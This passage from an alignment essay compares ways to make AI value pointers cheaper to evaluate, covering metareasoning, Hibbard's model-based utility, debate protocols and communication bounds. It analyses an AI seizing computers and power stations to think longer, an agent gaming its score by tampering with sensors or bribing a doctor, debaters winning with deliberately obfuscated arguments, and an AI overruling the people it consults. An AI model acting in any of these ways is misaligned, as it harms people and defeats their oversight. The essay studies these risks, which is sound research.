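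The principle refers directly to the user's values and beliefs. QACI doesn't have to, which the post's author considers a major advantage. An adapted version of the principle could require that an action almost certainly score at least as well as doing nothing. But then the AI would again be relying on its own estimate of the pointer, which the principle was supposed to prevent. The post's author had no worked-out version.

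### How long should the agent think?

Better estimates cost time and computing power, so an agent has to decide how much thinking is worthwhile. This is called *metareasoning*. In the notation for estimates after n steps of thought, the value of k more steps is

E[maxₐ Eₙ₊ₖ[U(a)]] − maxₐ Eₙ[U(a)] − cost

The first term is how good the agent expects its best option to look after more thought, and the second is how good its best option looks now. More thinking is useful only if it might change the choice.

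*Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, by Conitzer and Sandholm, describes a robot that can dig at one of three sites. Gold is worth 5 and is present at its site with probability 1/8. Silver is worth 3 and copper 2, and each is present at its site with probability 1/2. Not digging is worth 1. Without any tests, the robot should dig for silver, which is worth 1.5 on average. With time for two tests, it should test for silver first, then for gold if there is silver and for copper if there isn't. This raises the average to about 2.28, so the tests are worthwhile if they cost less than 0.78.

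Choosing the best tests can itself take too much computation. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that this choice is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large case quickly. This holds even if one step is enough to determine an action's value and the only possible values are −1, 0 and 1. An agent whose goal takes too much computation to evaluate therefore needs rules of thumb for deciding what to think about as well as what to do.

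The example of 100 actions shows how the benefit of adding computing power changes. Suppose the error variance is inversely proportional to the amount of computation, as it is when an agent averages independent estimates.

| Computation | Error variance | Average true value | Gain from the last fourfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 0.31 | – |
| 4 | 16 | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| 16 | 4 | 1.12 | 0.51 |
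| 64 | 1 | 1.77 | 0.65 |
| 256 | 1/4 | 2.24 | 0.47 |
| 1,024 | 1/16 | 2.43 | 0.19 |
| 4,096 | 1/64 | 2.49 | 0.06 |

Using four times as much computation on each estimate helps most when the estimates are mediocre. At that stage, using the extra computation to compare more actions also helps, but less. Comparing 400 actions with an error variance of 1 gives about 2.10, while comparing 100 actions with an error variance of 0.25 gives 2.24.

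An agent whose goal takes a lot of computation to evaluate therefore has a reason to acquire more computers. Almost any ambitious goal gives an agent some reason to do this, because planning takes computation, but an agent with a value pointer must also work out what its goal implies. This extra reason is strong if the agent's estimates are mediocre, more computation would improve them, delay would do little harm, and much depends on the decision. If one point in the table stands for the value of humanity's whole future, a gain of 0.06 points could justify building thousands of data centres.

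The agent has little incentive to get more computing power if its estimates are already good enough for the choice it faces, or if more computation wouldn't improve them. With the repeated hash, the agent would still be guessing if it had a million times as many computers. If it mainly lacks evidence about people, it would do better to talk to them.

The goal of exact evaluation gives an AI no practical reason to collect more computers, because taking over every computer on Earth would bring it practically no closer to simulating the universe. To have a reason, it would have to expect that more computers would lead to a shortcut or better estimates. Such improvements can come suddenly. In another of Conitzer and Sandholm's examples, a newspaper company plans its delivery routes, and five hours of computation save at most 2.5 units while six hours save 4. An agent that hopes for a similar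 jump might keep collecting computers even after its recent gains have become small.

The pointer also scores the act of acquiring computers. Seizing power stations to run the computers would harm people, and nearly everyone would object, which is good evidence that it would score low. An AI that takes this evidence seriously would use only the computing power that people choose to give it. The danger is an AI that treats all its current moral judgements as provisional until it has done more thinking, and seizes the computers to do that thinking.

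## Can the goal be made cheaper to evaluate without changing what it means?

An AI that acts on estimates would make fewer mistakes if its goal took less computation to evaluate. Researchers have proposed several ways to reduce the search for the person, the person's reflection, or the forecasting of actions' results. All of them involve a tradeoff, and some change what the goal refers to.

### Adding data about the person

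Numbering everyone on Earth takes only 33 bits, so a name, an address and a photograph would be more than enough to identify one living person to a reader who already knows what people are and where to find them. A program that starts from the laws of physics lacks that knowledge, so the designer has to give it either a way to recognise Earth or enough data to identify the person without doing so.

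Recordings are the easiest data to collect. Filming someone's waking hours for 80 years at 5 megabits per second would produce about 8 × 10¹⁵ bits, about 17 times the length of the stored brain image. But answering new questions would still require a model that fits the recording, and the shortest such model may again be a simulation of the whole universe. If the definition capped the model's running time, it would refer to a fast imitation of the filmed person, which might answer differently from the person when a question is unlike any in the recording.

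A brain scan removes the search and, together with rules for how nerve cells change over time, may also make the reflection feasible to compute. Suppose a simulation updates each of 10¹⁴ synapses ten times a second. One second of thought then takes 10¹⁵ operations, and a thousand years take about 3 × 10²⁵. Even if a faithful simulation needed 100,000 times as many operations per synapse, the total would be about 3 × 10³⁰, still below Lloyd's figure of 10³¹ operations for all human-built computers over two years.

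This works only if the person doesn't have the powerful computer in Christiano's 2012 goal, because evaluating the goal would otherwise include the computer's calculations. Giving the person a hundred colleagues and a library would add comparatively little computation. But without the computer, the person can't work out the consequences of the AI's actions, so the AI has to forecast them.

The definition also becomes 500 trillion bits long, far too long for anyone to proofread. If the scanner misreads some synapses, the definition refers to a slightly different person, and later discoveries about the real person won't correct it.

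### Pointing at the AI's model of the world

An AI that works among people will already have some representation of them, so a goal could refer to that representation instead of searching through physics. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, gave an early statement of this idea. He wanted to stop agents from deceiving themselves. If an agent's score depends only on what it observes, it may do best by tampering with its own sensors. Hibbard's agent first learns a model of its environment and then computes its score from the state of that model:

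λ(h) = the program q that maximises P(h | q) · 2^(−|q|)

u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, λ(h)) · u_λ(h, z)

Here h is the history of the agent's actions and observations, and λ(h) is the model that best balances fit and shortness. Each z is a possible history of the model's internal state, including things the agent never observed, and u_λ(h, z) is the score if z is the true history.

Since the agent has to learn the model, the designer can't name the model's parts in advance. Instead, the designer writes a description, and a matching procedure searches the model for a part that fits. Hibbard's example is a score of 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. The description of John Smith could include text, images and recordings.

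Hibbard works through a toy world with three on-off variables. The agent sees two of them and scores a point whenever its action equals the third. What it sees repeats every seven steps. Two on-off variables have only four combinations, so they couldn't produce this pattern alone, and the agent infers a hidden third variable. The agent can override its sensors, but about one step in a hundred breaks the pattern, so without real observations it would soon lose track of the hidden variable. It therefore leaves its sensors alone. He notes that in a world without chance, an agent with an accurate model would not have this reason to keep observing.

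The matching procedure has to search only the agent's model, which is tiny compared with a universe. Hibbard proves that the whole score takes finitely many steps to compute if the agent uses certain standard kinds of finite model and the matching procedure always halts. Forecasting adds little computation, because the agent uses the same model to plan. Using the model doesn't reduce the computation needed for reflection, however. A goal about John Smith's health requires no reflection, but one about his opinion after a thousand years of thought still requires all of it.

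The description might also match nothing. In the toy world, "the variable that the agent can't see" refers to nothing if the model contains no hidden variable, and is ambiguous if it contains two. Hibbard's agent then either fails or keeps learning in case something matches later. He accepts that every such goal therefore depends on an assumption about the world, and thinks human designers know enough about the physical world to make good assumptions.

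Matching the description to the wrong variable is more dangerous than finding no match, because the agent keeps acting. Suppose John Smith's doctor has never made a mistake. A model with a variable for what the doctor reports then fits the evidence as well as one with a variable for John's health. If the description matches the report, the agent can get a high score by bribing the doctor.

Hibbard also expects the match to change as the agent learns. A model-based goal can come to refer to something different when the AI revises its model, whereas QACI's referent stays the same even though the AI's estimates may change. Matching is even harder in modern AI systems, because training produces billions of unlabeled numbers. ARC's problem of eliciting latent knowledge is largely about finding such a match.

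### Real people who pass the decision on

An appendix to ARC's report on that problem contains a newer definition of utility, which Christiano prefers to his 2012 version. It replaces one long reflection in a simulated room with a chain of people living ordinary lives under the AI's protection. Each person deliberates a little and then chooses a possible later person to take over the decision. The AI predicts who will be at the end of the chain and what they would want.

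Christiano doubted that a powerful AI could reason about the old definition, so the new one relies on abilities that a dangerous AI would need anyway, which are making easy predictions about people and predicting the results of its plans. He worried less that the old definition depended on people in circumstances unlike any real person's, who might reach bad or at least different conclusions. He also wanted questions that realistic methods could get an AI to answer honestly. He doubted that these would include mathematical facts far too complex for people to derive, such as the output of his 2012 program.

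A commenter on the new definition objected that the chain might lead to someone in a world the AI considers very unlikely. An AI can gain power by predicting likely futures, so it might not be especially good at predicting that person. Christiano answered that he wanted the chain to pass only through people very similar to those who will actually exist, and ideally indistinguishable from them.

The commenter also asked how a person in the distant future, busy with their own life, could advise on a decision today. Briefing a copy of them in a virtual room would bring back the artificial setting that the new definition was meant to avoid. Christiano would instead ask each person only what they want their own future to look like. If the AI can't provide that future, perhaps because it gathered too few resources early on, that counts against the early plan, and the AI looks for another.

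He didn't think this could work in its strongest form. People may become wiser and recognise that something in their past was bad. But if they report it, the AI will choose a different course, and they will never exist. They therefore have a reason to claim they are satisfied.

A long chain also has many steps at which an error can occur. If people pass the decision on once a day, a thousand years takes about 365,000 steps. If the chance of choosing somebody untrustworthy is one in a million at each step, the chance of at least one bad choice is about 31%. If it is one in 10,000, a bad choice is practically certain. These figures assume that errors are independent and that nobody later in the chain can undo one. The second assumption may be too pessimistic, since a successor who is merely careless could still pass the decision to somebody better.

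The new definition removes the search, because the AI already knows the people at the start of the chain. It turns the reflection into many small predictions about daily life. The forecasting becomes harder, since the AI has to predict both the results of its actions and whom the people affected would trust. Christiano also gives up precision, because the value of the new definition depends on the predictions of the AI's own model.

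### Letting two AIs argue about the answer

*Debate*, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, makes a hard question easier to judge. Two AIs argue for opposite answers, and a person decides who won. For example, if the AIs disagree about whether a chess move wins for White, they can play the game out. Assuming both play perfectly, a judge who knows only the rules can see who was right by watching one line of perhaps 80 moves, instead of examining 10¹²⁰ lines.

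A judge whose time is limited to some power of the question's length can check the answer to any problem in the complexity class NP, given a short proof. "AI Safety via Debate" (2018) shows that the same judge can get correct answers to every problem in PSPACE by listening to two perfect debaters. PSPACE contains all problems that a computer can solve with memory limited in the same way, however long the calculation takes, and most computer scientists believe it is much larger than NP.

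*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) explains how debaters can break up a long calculation. One debater claims to have a correct record of every step. The opponent picks the half of the record that they say contains a mistake, and the debaters keep splitting that half until they disagree about a single step. A person could then judge the dispute by checking only that step. Reaching it takes 399 rounds for a calculation of 10¹²⁰ steps, which is long enough to represent the entire history of the universe.

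Only the judge saves any work, though. To pick the right half every time, the honest debater has to know where the mistake is, and in a debate about the history of the universe, neither debater could know this. A dishonest debater can exploit this with an *obfuscated argument*, one whose flaw would take too much computation to find.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a number x that is the product of two large primes. Both debaters know from a quick test that x isn't prime, but the dishonest one argues that it is. He divides the numbers between 1 and x into intervals and claims that each interval contains no factor of x. At least one of these claims must be false, but his opponent can't find out which without factoring x, and no known method does that quickly for large numbers. The dishonest debater therefore wins, even though both debaters know his argument is wrong. Arguments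 of this kind also appeared unprompted in earlier debate experiments.

An earlier protocol avoided the problem by making the debater write out the whole argument in a form that people can check. That protects the honest side but gives up most of the reduction in evaluation work.

### Prover and estimator

In the new protocol, one AI, the *prover*, breaks its claim into smaller claims. Its opponent, the *estimator*, now only has to give the probability that each smaller claim is true, rather than find the flaw. The prover then picks a claim whose probability it thinks is wrong and says whether that probability is too high or too low. They repeat the process with that claim, and in the last round a person decides whether the claim is true. The prover earns points only if it named the right direction, and the points are proportional to the estimator's error.

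Suppose a dishonest prover makes ten claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither the prover nor the estimator can tell which. The estimator gives each claim a 10% chance of being false. Whichever claim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimator is off by only 0.1. If the prover does the same thing in the next round, the error shrinks to 0.01, so the prover can't benefit from a flaw that neither AI can find.

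Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for every prover there is an estimator that keeps the prover's undeserved reward close to zero. The estimator uses a limited multiple of the prover's computation, but that multiple can be large because it includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of smaller claims per round. With nine claims, that factor alone is about 134 million. The guarantee holds on average over many questions, so the judge can still be wrong about a particular one.

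For an honest prover to win, it needs correct answers to all the smaller claims, and its argument has to be *stable*. If each of the smaller answers has at most a probability ε of being wrong, then

P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ · ε

where ρ is a constant that measures how sensitive the argument is. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the conclusion follows the majority. To overturn it, one in four of the favourable studies would have to be wrong, so ρ is 4. A proof with 100 steps is much more delicate, because one wrong step ruins it. If each step has a 1% chance of being the wrong one, and exactly one always is, the proof always fails, so ρ is 100.

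Training takes roughly ρᵈ debates to give a useful signal, where d is the number of rounds. In the simpler kind of debate, where the opponent challenges claims at random, it takes qᵈ.

| Argument | q | d | ρ | Random challenges, qᵈ | Prover and estimator, ρᵈ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of nine claims, with six on the winning side | 9 | 5 | 3 | 59,049 | 243 |
| Proof in which every part must hold | 10 | 2 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
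| Record of 10¹²⁰ steps, split in half each round | 2 | 399 | 2 | 10¹²⁰ | 10¹²⁰ |

The protocol therefore greatly reduces the work of evaluation when a conclusion rests on many independent pieces of evidence, but it doesn't help when the conclusion rests on a single chain of steps, each depending on the one before. A literal evaluation of a value pointer is such a chain. No prover could answer questions about every part of it either, as the protocol also requires.

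A question about a pointer might be answerable with a more stable argument, though. To argue that a person would never approve of poisoning the water supply, a prover could cite what they have said, what they have done and what similar people think. The conclusion would still hold if some of this evidence turned out to be wrong. Debate using such arguments could help an AI improve its estimates without evaluating the goal. If the only available argument is unstable, the protocol rejects it even when its conclusion is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safer mistake, because the protocol can't distinguish good unstable arguments from bad ones.

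The proof shows that a good estimator exists but gives no practical way to build one. It constructs the estimator by repeatedly comparing the estimator's probabilities with the true answers, which would take exponential computing power to obtain. Developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds a good estimator. Kosoy's optimal predictors have a similar problem, because their built-in advice may take too much computation to work out.

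The theory is also recent, and the original preprint defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong. Three additional authors found the error and fixed it in a July 2026 revision. Experiments on debate have mostly used language models as both debaters and judges. Some results on standard question sets are encouraging, but the experiments don't test whether debate works on questions that nobody can check.

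The theorem assumes that people's judgement in the last round is correct. This is a substantial assumption for a value pointer, which is meant to get past the mistakes of people who haven't thought for long. If everyone alive today shares a moral blind spot, a perfectly run debate will reproduce it.

### A minimum amount of communication

Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, looks for costs that no method can avoid. In his model, N agents, some human and some AI, have different beliefs about M objectives. They exchange messages until, for each objective, any two agents' estimates differ by at most ε with high probability. The agents are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power. Nayebi proves that in some cases they still have to exchange at least

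constant × M · N² · log(1/ε)

bits. With 1,000 objectives, ten agents and an ε of 0.001, this comes to about a million bits times the constant. A million bits is only 125 kilobytes, so for a moderate number of objectives the bound isn't much of an obstacle. It becomes one if M is enormous, for instance if every possible state of the world needs its own objective.

A stronger bound applies to agents that first reconcile their beliefs by a particular method, if each bit of a message can shift the evidence only by a limited factor. It replaces log(1/ε) with Dν + log(1/ε), where D is the number of possible states and ν measures how far apart the agents' beliefs start. If it takes 300 yes-or-no facts to describe a state, D is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Even with one objective, two agents and a ν of 0.1, the bound is then about 8 × 10⁸⁹ bits, which is close to Lloyd's estimate of how much the universe could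 store, leaving out gravity. Nayebi also gives a procedure that always reaches agreement eventually, so these bounds only limit how quickly agents can agree.

Neither bound measures the computation needed to evaluate a pointer, because both count communication between agents with unlimited computing power. They are relevant to how an AI learns what a pointer implies. In an online discussion of the result, a reader suggested that an AI could learn nearly everything about human values from its training data, so people would only need to supply a pointer to them. The reply was that a pointer is a compressed index into a large set of possibilities, and someone has to supply the bits that narrow the set down, during training or later. The reader agreed but pointed out that training data already contains about 10¹⁵ bits, and that some bits are much easier to obtain than others.

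The bounds hold for the hardest cases, in which learning about one objective reveals little about the rest, so the reader's point seems right for objectives that follow patterns. Someone's views on honesty, promises and fraud are closely related, so an AI that learns one can guess much about the others. But on questions where long reflection would overturn today's views, the data may contain very little of what the AI needs. Agreement wouldn't settle those questions either, since people and an AI can agree on a prediction about a thousand-year reflection and both be wrong.

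Nayebi concludes that people should agree on a small set of values for AI systems instead of trying to encode all of them. This would make evaluation much easier, but it replaces the pointer with a list, which can leave values out.

### Same referent or different goal?

One way to tell whether a change preserves a goal is to imagine that someone finishes the full calculation and the result contradicts the easier method. The goal is unchanged if the AI should then follow the full calculation, because the easier method was only a way of estimating the original goal. If the AI should still follow the easier method, the designers have changed the goal.

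Using an accurate brain scan of the intended person preserves what the goal refers to, as long as the rest of the definition stays the same. If the definition no longer gives that person a powerful computer, the referent changes, because someone who can simulate universes may reach different conclusions from someone with a library. A goal defined in terms of the AI's model keeps its referent only while its description matches the right part of that model. Christiano's newer definition deliberately changes the referent by using a chain of people instead of the person in his 2012 simulation. If the two disagreed, Christiano would have reasons to trust the chain, because its members live in circumstances closer to ours.

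Whether debate changes the goal's meaning depends on how developers use the verdicts. An AI can treat a verdict as evidence of what a person would conclude after long reflection, and discount it where the judges are likely to be wrong. But if developers train the AI to maximize rewards based on the verdicts, it may learn to pursue whatever wins debates, even where the judges are wrong.

Changing what a goal means is sometimes safer than preserving it. An AI that keeps the original goal, and treats every easier method of evaluation only as evidence about it, can overrule the people it consults whenever it is confident that longer reflection would support its decision. Nobody can check whether that confidence is justified. A goal that lets real people make the final decision may describe what they would ultimately want less accurately, but they can find out when the AI gets it wrong.
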